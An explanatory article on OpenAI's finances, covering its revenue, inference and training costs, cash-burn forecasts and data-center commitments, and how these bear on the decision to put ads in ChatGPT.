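# OpenAI's Finances and the Decision to Put Ads in ChatGPT

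## How OpenAI earns and spends money, and when the ads came

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions, writes text and computer code, and increasingly carries out tasks for its users. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and reorganized its business as a for-profit corporation in 2025. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Sarah Friar its finance chief. ChatGPT carried no ads for its first three years. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them, and showed the first ones in February. In 2025 it had spent more than two and a half dollars for every dollar it earned. To judge how far these losses explain the ads, readers need to know where the company's money comes from, where it goes, and what the published figures count.

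### Who pays, and who doesn't

Friar (2026) describes OpenAI's sources of revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, an essay on the company's website. Individuals buy monthly ChatGPT subscriptions for better models and higher usage limits. Employers buy workplace plans for their staff and pay extra for heavy use. Software developers pay to use an API, a connection that lets their own programs send requests to OpenAI's models, and the price depends on how much text the models process. The newest sources are commissions on shopping and, since February 2026, advertising. Business customers brought in more than half of all revenue by the summer of 2026, according to the investor-research site Sacra.

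The ads are aimed at ChatGPT's users, few of whom pay. Around the time of the ad announcement, ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users, and only about 5 percent of them subscribed, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. By early December 2026, the share had grown to about 8 percent, based on OpenAI's figures of 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, cited in Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

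OpenAI chose this arrangement. Friar says the free tier "drives broad adoption", and a person who has never tried ChatGPT is unlikely to start by paying for it. Almost 90 percent of weekly users also live outside the United States and Canada, and India and Brazil are among the largest markets. The standard American subscription of $20 a month is expensive in much of the world, so OpenAI also sells Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States and about $5 in India. Only the free and Go tiers carry ads.

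### What a free answer costs

OpenAI's largest expense is making new models. Training a model means running enormous quantities of data through it on thousands of chips and adjusting it in the process. For every model it releases, OpenAI also runs many experiments that it doesn't release. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. That included about $8.3 billion for compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that AI models need), $4.6 billion for staff, much of it in shares, and about $1 billion for data, including the human experts who help produce it.

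OpenAI also pays for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. This cost grows with every question, unlike the cost of training a model, which doesn't depend on how many people use it.

An extra user adds more to a chatbot's costs than to an ordinary website's. A newspaper stores an article once and sends out copies, so the millionth reader costs it almost nothing. ChatGPT composes each reply afresh from fragments of words called tokens, and the chips have to run the model's calculations again for each token. A single reply is cheap (Friar writes of costs "measured in cents per million tokens"), but hundreds of millions of people ask for replies every week. Even a high subscription price doesn't guarantee a profit if the customer uses ChatGPT heavily. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because "people use it much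 more than we expected", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users cost OpenAI around $4 billion in inference in 2025. They start from reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference that year, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. Around 850 million people were using ChatGPT without paying at the end of the year, so the cost comes to a little under $5 per free user. The actual figure is somewhat higher, because the average number of free users over the year was smaller.

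Serving free users greatly reduces OpenAI's margins. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* put the company's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, at about 70 percent in October 2025. For the whole of 2025, The Decoder gives an adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, of 33 percent. Free users account for most of the difference. Revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion. Subtracting the $4.5 billion spent on inference for paying users leaves 66 percent of that, and subtracting the $4 billion spent on free users as well leaves about 35 percent. Ordinary software companies keep 60 to 80 percent, so OpenAI's margin is in the normal range only if the cost of free users is excluded.

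It is less clear where that $4 billion appears in OpenAI's accounts. The Information, a technology news outlet, has described start-ups that book part of their inference costs as marketing, which raises the reported gross margin without changing the overall loss. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's reported marketing costs for the first half of 2025 included free users' inference, because those costs had risen so sharply. Leaked accounts are mostly evidence against this. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, found that OpenAI's charges from Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing, included $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and only $527 million under sales and marketing. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also buys computing from other firms. A gross margin for OpenAI is therefore of little use unless we know whether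 it includes the cost of serving free users.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the Free tier can turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

OpenAI loses money mainly because of what it spends on developing models, not because of free users. Sevilla and colleagues looked at the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 and its close variant GPT-5.1 were the company's leading models. Revenue was about $6 billion. Inference for all users, including free ones, cost about $4 billion, staff $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore came close to breaking even on these costs, before Microsoft took its contractual share of revenue, reportedly about 20 percent. But OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and gross profit from the models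 over the next four months was only about $2 billion. By then a Google model had arguably overtaken GPT-5, and OpenAI replaced it, which left little time to recover the development costs.

### One quarter, four results

Reports on OpenAI's finances use several measures, often in the same paragraph, and these can differ by many billions of dollars. The first quarter of 2026 is an example. On June 16 The Information published figures from documents OpenAI had shared with its shareholders. Reuters's *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026) gives the revenue and cash burn. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* also gives the losses, and 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the costs behind them.

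The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. Those costs include pay in shares, which uses no cash. The net loss also counts everything else that accounting rules require, such as interest and changes in the value of what the company owns or owes. Cash burn is how much more cash the company pays out than it takes in over a period, not counting new money from investors.

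| First quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 |
| Cost of revenue, mostly inference | −3.5 |
| Research and development | −8.6 |
| Other running costs (by subtraction) | −2.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **−9.3** |
| Revaluation of investors' rights | −12.4 |
| Other items (by subtraction) | +0.4 |
| **Net loss** | **−21.3** |
| | |
| Operating loss, again | −9.3 |
| Pay in shares, added back | +2.3 |
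| Timing of payments and other items (by subtraction) | +3.3 |
| **Cash burn** | **−3.7** |

Research and development alone cost 50% more than the company's entire revenue, which explains the operating loss. The net loss also reflects changes in the value of rights OpenAI had given investors. These were rights to convert their stakes into shares, and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI records these rights as debts and revalues them as the company's worth changes. When the company becomes more valuable, the debts grow and OpenAI records the increase as a loss, although no money changes hands. The net loss is therefore largely irrelevant to why OpenAI might need advertising.

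Cash burn is much smaller than the operating loss, partly because some pay is in shares. Without that pay, the loss would have been about $7 billion, which agrees with The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, where the adjusted operating loss is 122 percent of revenue. Much of the remaining $3.3 billion gap is probably due to timing. A company records the cost of renting servers when it uses them but may pay the bill months later; at the end of 2025, on Zitron's figures, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion. Customers who pay for a year in advance also provide cash well before the company records all of it as revenue. These effects can reverse, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* cautions that the burn could swing from one quarter to the next.

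OpenAI's cash and securities rose from $40 billion to $73 billion during the quarter because it closed a very large funding round in late March. Cash burn leaves that money out, since counting it as income would make the company appear to have earned it. Dividing the cash in hand by the burn gives the runway, or how long the money would last. At the first quarter's pace, $73 billion would last almost five years, but OpenAI expected to burn cash much faster than that.

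Headlines most often quote annualized revenue, also called run rate or ARR, which takes the revenue of a recent month or quarter and scales it up to twelve months. For a company growing quickly, this figure is much higher than the revenue it has earned over the past year. Friar's essay puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 at more than $20 billion, while its audited revenue for that year was $13.07 billion. Both can be right, because OpenAI took in about $1.7 billion in December, which would make $20 billion over twelve months, but it had its first billion-dollar month only in July.

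The measure has no official definition either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that some companies extrapolate from a single day, and that OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its own figure. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In September 2026 the headline numbers were $65 billion for OpenAI's rival Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, but the two firms count revenue differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) estimates that counting it more consistently would shrink Anthropic's lead from $25 billion to about $20 billion.

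### How far to trust the numbers

OpenAI is privately held, so it does not have to publish its accounts as companies listed on an American stock exchange do. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for an initial public offering, a first sale of shares to the public, but it now plans to wait until 2027 to list. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from leaks, forecasts that OpenAI has shown to investors, and its own announcements.

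The leaks vary in reliability. The most reliable are the 2025 accounts that Zitron, a writer very critical of the AI industry, obtained in June 2026, because an auditor had checked them and the *Financial Times* independently verified the documents. The first-quarter figures come from papers written for shareholders, who are entitled to accurate information, but Reuters could not immediately confirm them. The 70 percent compute margin comes from one unnamed person. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) reported that OpenAI, when asked about the margin, said only that it had not released the figures.

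Forecasts deserve more suspicion as a guide to what will happen. A company raising money has reason to be optimistic, and AI companies find their costs hard to predict even when they try to be realistic. OpenAI aimed for an adjusted gross margin of 46 percent in 2025 and achieved 33 percent. Forecasts are better evidence of what OpenAI's managers were planning for, which may be more useful for understanding a decision such as the one to sell ads.

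Company statements are usually accurate, but a company's choice of what to report can mislead. OpenAI announced more than 50 million subscribers in February 2026 and more than 100 million in December. The two figures aren't directly comparable because, as Faisal points out, the February figure covered only consumers and the December figure includes business plans.

Outside estimates of OpenAI's finances are only as accurate as their inputs. Sevilla and colleagues' careful estimate of research and development spending in 2025 was $15 billion, about $4 billion below the figure in the audited accounts that later leaked.

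### The main dates

- **December 1, 2025:** Altman declares a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of internal urgency, to improve ChatGPT, and postpones the work on ads.
- **January 16, 2026:** OpenAI announces that it will test ads in the Free and Go tiers.
- **January 18, 2026:** Friar publishes the essay on OpenAI's revenue and computing power.
- **January 26, 2026:** Altman says that OpenAI will slow its hiring.
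- **February 9, 2026:** The first ads appear, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers.

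## The cash-burn forecasts

In September 2025, four months before OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT, The Information reported that the company expected to burn $115 billion of cash from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had forecast six months earlier. ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than planned, but computing costs were growing faster still. Wong (2025) reported in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* that developing models had also become more expensive than OpenAI expected.

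In the spring of 2025, OpenAI planned to burn $46 billion over four years and start generating cash in 2029, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025). In the September forecast, the burn kept growing until 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gives the amounts: $17 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027, $47 billion in 2028 and $8 billion in 2029, followed by a surplus of $38 billion in 2030. The $17 billion figure that journalists were quoting when OpenAI chose ads therefore comes from The Information's September report. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* repeated it at the end of December, citing only "leaked figures".

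In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal obtained further forecasts from documents that OpenAI had shared with investors over the summer. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) summarizes them. OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57 percent of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027. It expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, or three-quarters of that year's revenue, and a profit by 2030 on revenue of about $200 billion. These figures seem to belong to the same plan as the $17 billion, because $17 billion is 57 percent of $30 billion, the revenue that OpenAI was still forecasting for 2026 in February 2026.

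Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was planning to spend much less. It expected to burn about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9 percent in 2027, and to break even in 2028. By these forecasts, OpenAI would burn roughly 14 times as much cash as Anthropic before making a profit. Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and avoided image and video generation, which need a lot of computing power. OpenAI was serving hundreds of millions of people who paid nothing, and was also working on a video app, a web browser and a consumer device.

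Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. Her claim has some merit, because revenue in late 2025 came close to covering all of OpenAI's costs except research and development. But if OpenAI had stopped developing models, it would have fallen behind competitors within months. The Economist points out that Google's Gemini 3 had just outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on many measures.

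### HSBC's estimate of the shortfall

In November 2025 analysts at the bank HSBC calculated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030. Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*, gives their main assumptions:

- Cloud computing and AI infrastructure would cost OpenAI $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030. This included recent contracts with Microsoft and Amazon.
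- OpenAI's revenue would grow to more than $213 billion in 2030.
- Its users would grow from 10 percent of the world's adults to 44 percent, and a larger share of them would pay.
- AI companies would take some of the digital advertising market.

HSBC was therefore already counting on some advertising revenue, two months before OpenAI announced any ads, and still found a large shortfall.

The calculation starts from free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid its running costs and investments. When it is negative, it is roughly the same as cash burn. Techzine reports that HSBC's model puts OpenAI's free cash flow through 2030 at $282 billion, and lists three other sources of money: $26 billion from Nvidia's promised investments and the sale of shares in the chipmaker AMD, $24 billion in unused credit and equity facilities, and $17.5 billion in available cash. Techzine treats the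 $282 billion as money coming in, but Lichtenberg reports that the free cash flow is negative, and the sum roughly works only if it is. A burn of $282 billion minus the three other amounts leaves about $215 billion, close to HSBC's result.

HSBC also considered what might close the gap. If 20 percent of users paid instead of 10 percent, OpenAI would earn another $194 billion, which would almost close the gap if the extra subscribers cost nothing to serve. But only about 5 percent of users were paying at the time, so even reaching 10 percent would have required doubling that share. HSBC's other options included winning more of the digital advertising market and using computing power much more efficiently.

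### What the money is for

The Decoder reports that in its forecasts from early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. It planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, more than the $30 billion it expected in revenue. For 2027 it planned to spend around $65 billion on training and expected around $62 billion in revenue, so it would have burned cash in both years even if answering users had cost nothing.

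Altman argues that this will improve as the company grows and training becomes a smaller share of its costs. The Economist objects that training costs keep rising because OpenAI has to keep up with its rivals. By Zitron's figures, research and development cost 211 percent of revenue in 2024 and 147 percent in 2025, which supports Altman. But the figure was about 150 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so the improvement had stopped, at least for a while.

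Inference is the other large cost, and it quadrupled in 2025. Demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded expectations, so OpenAI had to buy computing capacity at short notice and at higher prices. Its adjusted gross margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, although it had planned for 46 percent. The 13-point shortfall came to about $1.7 billion, which is small next to the research bill. At the $200 billion in annual revenue OpenAI expects later, the same shortfall would be $26 billion a year. OpenAI now forecasts margins of 52 to 67 percent and no longer expects to reach its goal of 70 percent by 2029.

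Ads could particularly help OpenAI's gross margin, because they bring in money from users whose answers it already pays to generate. They would have to become a very large business to cover much of the cost of training.

### The results for 2025

The audited accounts that Zitron obtained allow a comparison between OpenAI's last two full years.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
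| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| General and administrative costs | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| **Operating loss** | **8.8** | **20.9** |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **5.1** | **38.5** |

Revenue grew by $9.4 billion and costs by $21.5 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $2.30 of extra costs. Research and development spending alone grew by more than revenue. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs. Of this, $10.6 billion was for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly model training.

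The gross margin in these accounts is 43 percent, compared with OpenAI's adjusted margin of 33 percent. The adjusted figure is apparently lower because it subtracts about $1.3 billion of costs that the accounts list under other headings.

The net loss is so large mainly because OpenAI had to revalue its investors' rights. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report in which a person familiar with the matter said this charge came from OpenAI's old corporate structure. The newspaper reported that the charge was not expected to recur, but OpenAI recorded another $12.4 billion of such charges in the first quarter of 2026.

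OpenAI burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025, much less than its operating loss and slightly less than the $9 billion it had forecast in the autumn. Much of the operating loss came from share-based pay and Microsoft computing credits, neither of which required OpenAI to pay cash. This probably also explains why the investor documents from the summer put OpenAI's 2025 spending at only $1.69 per dollar of revenue, while the audited figure is $2.60.

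In 2025, OpenAI's revenue and cash burn were both slightly better than forecast. If financial pressure led the company to announce ads in January 2026, that pressure came from the losses it expected in the following years.

### From $17 billion to $45 billion

OpenAI raised its cash-burn forecast for 2026 twice after that. In February, the month the first ads appeared, The Information reported that the company expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, and $111 billion more through 2030 than it had previously forecast. On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported a forecast of $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives the accompanying revenue forecast for 2026 as $35 billion.

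| Date of forecast | Burn in 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | Burn as share of revenue | Burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | – | – | $20 billion |
| September 2025 | $17 billion | about $30 billion (implied) | 57% | $35 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $30 billion | 83% | $57 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $35 billion | 129% | $40 billion |

OpenAI once planned to burn 57 cents for every dollar it earned in 2026, but it now expects to burn about $1.29. It also expects $5 billion more revenue than it forecast in February, so weak sales can't explain the change. Its total cash spending, estimated roughly by adding burn to revenue, rose from $55 billion in the February plan to $80 billion in the December one.

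The extra spending came mostly in the second half of the year. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves more than $41 billion for the other three, or almost $14 billion per quarter. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes stock compensation, was between $10 billion and $11 billion in both the second and third quarters. Unless the fourth-quarter loss is far larger, OpenAI has been burning more cash than it has been recording in losses. This can happen when a company pays old bills, pays for computing in advance or buys equipment.

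OpenAI didn't expect any of this in January 2026, so the $45 billion can't have been a reason for choosing ads. The managers who chose them were working with the $17 billion forecast, or perhaps early versions of the $25 billion one.

The forecast for 2027, by contrast, fell from $57 billion to $40 billion. OpenAI now expects to burn $85 billion over the two years, slightly more than the $82 billion it expected in February, with more of it in the first year. The lower figure for 2027 depends on revenue, which OpenAI expects to triple to about $105 billion. In February it had expected $62 billion.

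Forecasts for the rest of the decade have changed just as much. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2026, based on a July presentation, that OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that this was an improvement on the roughly $305 billion that OpenAI had projected in May. But the July figure was still about $100 billion worse than the February forecasts, which add up to about $179 billion for the same five years. The projected burn could fall between May and July while planned computing costs rose because OpenAI's partners pay for much of the construction, and their spending isn't included in OpenAI's cash burn.

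These revisions make HSBC's estimate look better. When HSBC put the burn at $282 billion, OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 to 2030 added up to only about $69 billion. Eight months later OpenAI forecast almost the same burn as HSBC, but using different assumptions. It planned to spend more on computing than HSBC had assumed, and it expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, compared with HSBC's $213 billion. If OpenAI spends as planned and HSBC is right about revenue, the burn will be much larger than either forecast.

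### Revenue and losses in 2026

OpenAI's revenue grew slowly in the spring of 2026 and very quickly in the summer.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Adjusted loss as share of revenue | 122% | 150% | 109% |
| Operating loss including pay in shares | 9.3 | – | 13.5 |

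OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent in the second quarter, which disappointed investors. The company told them privately that growth had sped up since it released new models in July, but gave no numbers (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*). Third-quarter results supported this claim, with revenue rising by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, almost three times the figure of a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, large price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a customer.

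Reports on the third quarter give two different losses. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of $10.9 billion is adjusted to exclude pay in shares. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, puts that pay at $2.6 billion, and adding it gives the $13.5 billion that the *Financial Times* reported. On either measure, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. But the adjusted loss shrank relative to revenue, as one would expect from Altman's argument about growth.

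Anthropic did far better than its own forecasts. In the second quarter, its revenue reached $11.6 billion, passing OpenAI's, and it made a small operating profit two years before it had planned to break even. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That was a loss of about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.35 for OpenAI.

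Accounting explains part of the difference in revenue. Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger but has little effect on the losses, because Anthropic also counts the partners' share as a cost. The *Financial Times* calculated that OpenAI's operating loss in this one quarter was larger than all the operating losses in Anthropic's history combined. The comparison suggests that a leading AI developer didn't have to lose money on OpenAI's scale in 2026, though it doesn't show that OpenAI could have copied Anthropic, which had many more business customers from the start.

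### The stall in late 2026

OpenAI's growth then stopped, at least temporarily. Its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September and had not changed by the end of November. This was about 20 percent below the company's internal target, Forlini writes, citing The Wall Street Journal. Customers had not increased their spending, and insiders largely blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. That can be only part of the explanation, because revenue had already been flat for several weeks when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November.

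The figure is also partly an estimate. Landymore reports that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year, based on their recent usage. A few weeks of unusually low or high usage can therefore change the figure.

The stall doesn't put the 2026 revenue forecast at risk. OpenAI's revenue was $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and an annualized $50 billion would add $12.5 billion in the fourth. That makes $34.9 billion, close to the $35 billion OpenAI expects for the year, so the company seems to have assumed no further growth before January.

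OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". A spokesperson told Forlini that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". The company also mentioned its cybersecurity products and said most of the technology's economic potential was still untapped. The growth in business revenue is impressive, but it came before the stall, so it doesn't answer the reports about October and November. Advertising was still small. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at an annualized $1 billion in August, about 2 percent of OpenAI's total in the autumn.

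A longer stall would matter much more in 2027. To earn $105 billion that year, OpenAI must average more than twice the monthly revenue it had at the end of November. The forecast burn of $40 billion implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue falls 20 percent short, as it did in November, and OpenAI doesn't cut its spending, it will burn about $61 billion.

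## The $1.4 trillion in data-center commitments

Computing power accounts for most of the spending in OpenAI's forecasts. The company has to reserve it years in advance because data centers take years to build, and in 2025 it announced a series of deals with chipmakers and cloud companies. Altman said in a livestream on October 28, 2025, that across these deals OpenAI was committed to developing 30 gigawatts of computing capacity for $1.4 trillion, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*.

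The industry measures data centers by the electricity they use. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to Friar's figures, so Altman was describing about 16 times as much.

Nine days later, Altman repeated the figure in a post on X and gave a time frame, writing that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (quoted in ITPro). "Looking at" is weaker than "committed to" and probably more accurate, because some of the deals were signed contracts and others were only plans.

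The total seems to come from multiplying gigawatts by a typical cost, not from adding up contract prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* gives an example from earlier that October. Deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave covered more than 20 gigawatts, and OpenAI executives put the cost at around $50 billion per gigawatt, or about $1 trillion in total. A deal with the chip designer Broadcom then added 10 gigawatts. Altman's $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt, in line with the "more than $40 billion" that a gigawatt cost at the time.

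If that is where the number came from, it is closer to a construction cost than to what OpenAI will pay, because OpenAI mostly rents its computing power. IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025) describes the Oracle contract as 4.5 gigawatts for $300 billion over five years, or about $67 billion per gigawatt. This is higher than the construction cost, presumably because it also covers electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit.

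### The deals behind the total

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, added up the announced deals in November 2025 and got $1.15 trillion.

| Supplier | $ billion | Where the amount comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 350 | Outside estimate: 10 gigawatts at $35 billion each |
| Oracle | 300 | Oracle's statements to investors: $60 billion a year for five years |
| Microsoft | 250 | OpenAI's announcement of October 2025 |
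| Nvidia | 100 | The most that Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI |
| AMD | 90 | Potential revenue from 6 gigawatts of chips, which Tunguz attributes to AMD |
| Amazon | 38 | Joint announcement of a seven-year contract |
| CoreWeave | 22 | Three contracts announced during 2025 |
| **Total** | **1,150** | |

The four cloud contracts, with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, total $610 billion, and companies disclosed all four prices. The other $540 billion is much less certain. OpenAI and Broadcom published no financial terms for their deal, so Tunguz estimated its value using an industry benchmark for the cost of a gigawatt.

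Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Tunguz counted the $100 billion investment as the price of those systems. At the price per gigawatt he used for Broadcom, Nvidia's 10 gigawatts would be worth $350 billion, and the total would be exactly $1.4 trillion.

The exact match is probably luck, because pricing AMD's 6 gigawatts the same way would add another $120 billion, and Altman announced the $1.4 trillion six days before OpenAI signed the Amazon contract. But two careful people could differ by $250 billion on the same deals, depending on how they count the Nvidia entry. HSBC's analysts arrived at more than $1.8 trillion, according to CRE Daily's *Funding Gap Threatens OpenAI Data Center Expansion*.

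Any such sum may also count some computing power twice. A cloud company's price covers the chips in its servers, so if OpenAI fulfills part of its commitment to Nvidia by renting Nvidia chips from Oracle, the same chips are counted under both companies.

OpenAI made another deal on January 14, 2026, two days before it announced ads. It agreed to use 750 megawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Cerebras through 2028. People familiar with the contract told Bloomberg it was worth more than $10 billion.

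### What the commitments oblige OpenAI to do

A compute commitment can be a firm purchase, in which the customer pays for a set amount of computing power even if it doesn't use it all. It can also be a deal in stages, in which each new batch of chips comes only after the previous one. Some "commitments" are announcements of what two companies hope to do.

OpenAI's deals with chipmakers are mostly staged or tentative. AMD was to deliver one gigawatt of chips starting in the second half of 2026 and the other five later. CRE Daily describes OpenAI's agreement to buy 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips as nonbinding. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as part of that arrangement, but within months, by February 2026, it was finalizing an investment of $30 billion instead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026).

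The cloud contracts look firmer, but outsiders don't know how firm. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730 billion of signed OpenAI contracts as of November 2026, and most have no disclosed cancellation terms. OpenAI has not published a filing that describes its contracts, as Anthropic had to when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Of Anthropic's $672 billion in contracts, $442 billion is non-cancelable, though Anthropic can still end them if a supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

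The $730 billion is only about half of the $1.4 trillion Altman announced, even though OpenAI had another year to sign contracts. For contracts that specify only an upper limit, the $730 billion includes the full limit. A large part of the $1.4 trillion was therefore not a legal obligation, at least not yet.

Friar defended the arrangement in a January 2026 essay, writing that OpenAI keeps its balance sheet "light" by "partnering rather than owning" and commits capital "in tranches", or portions, "against real demand signals". By her account, OpenAI can reserve a lot of capacity early and decide later how much of it to pay for.

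OpenAI's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 support what Friar says about ownership. The company had no debt and spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. But it also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. It can have these commitments and no debt because a company generally records a debt only once it has received something it hasn't paid for. A contract to rent servers in 2029 creates no debt in 2026, even if the company can't cancel it.

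Critics doubt that OpenAI can meet these obligations. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments." In late January 2026, IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* reported estimates from investment banks that more than $80 billion of deferred commitments would fall due that year. The banks expected OpenAI to be $20 billion short in 2026 and about $130 billion short over the following two years. They were competing for OpenAI's business at the time, so they had some reason to stress how much money it needed to raise. OpenAI said the estimates "aren't accurate".

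The $80 billion does look too high. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later testified in court that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to AI Usage Global's *OpenAI Projects $50 Billion Compute Spend for 2026*. But the banks were right that OpenAI needed new money. It began 2026 with about $40 billion in cash and now expects to burn $45 billion by the end of the year.

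Friar's description fits the chip deals better than the cloud contracts, and she may have had doubts herself. In April 2026, three months after her essay, The Information reported that she had privately questioned whether slowing revenue growth could support about $600 billion of spending commitments. Usvyatsky (2026), an accounting researcher, cites that report in *Between Headlines and Numbers* and wants regulators to ask OpenAI how enforceable the commitments are and whether it can reduce or end them. HSBC faced the same uncertainty in its forecast and called OpenAI's flexibility an "unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*.

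### Why $175 billion a year is misleading

Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year. That is nearly nine times OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, and about 13 times its revenue for the full year, $13.1 billion.

These ratios compare bills due in the early 2030s with revenue from 2025. OpenAI's payments start low and rise steeply, because a supplier can't charge for a data center it hasn't built. Oracle's contract, the largest with a disclosed price, begins only in 2027. Brockman's $50 billion figure for 2026 is less than a third of the $175 billion annual average, and about 1.4 times the revenue OpenAI expects for the year.

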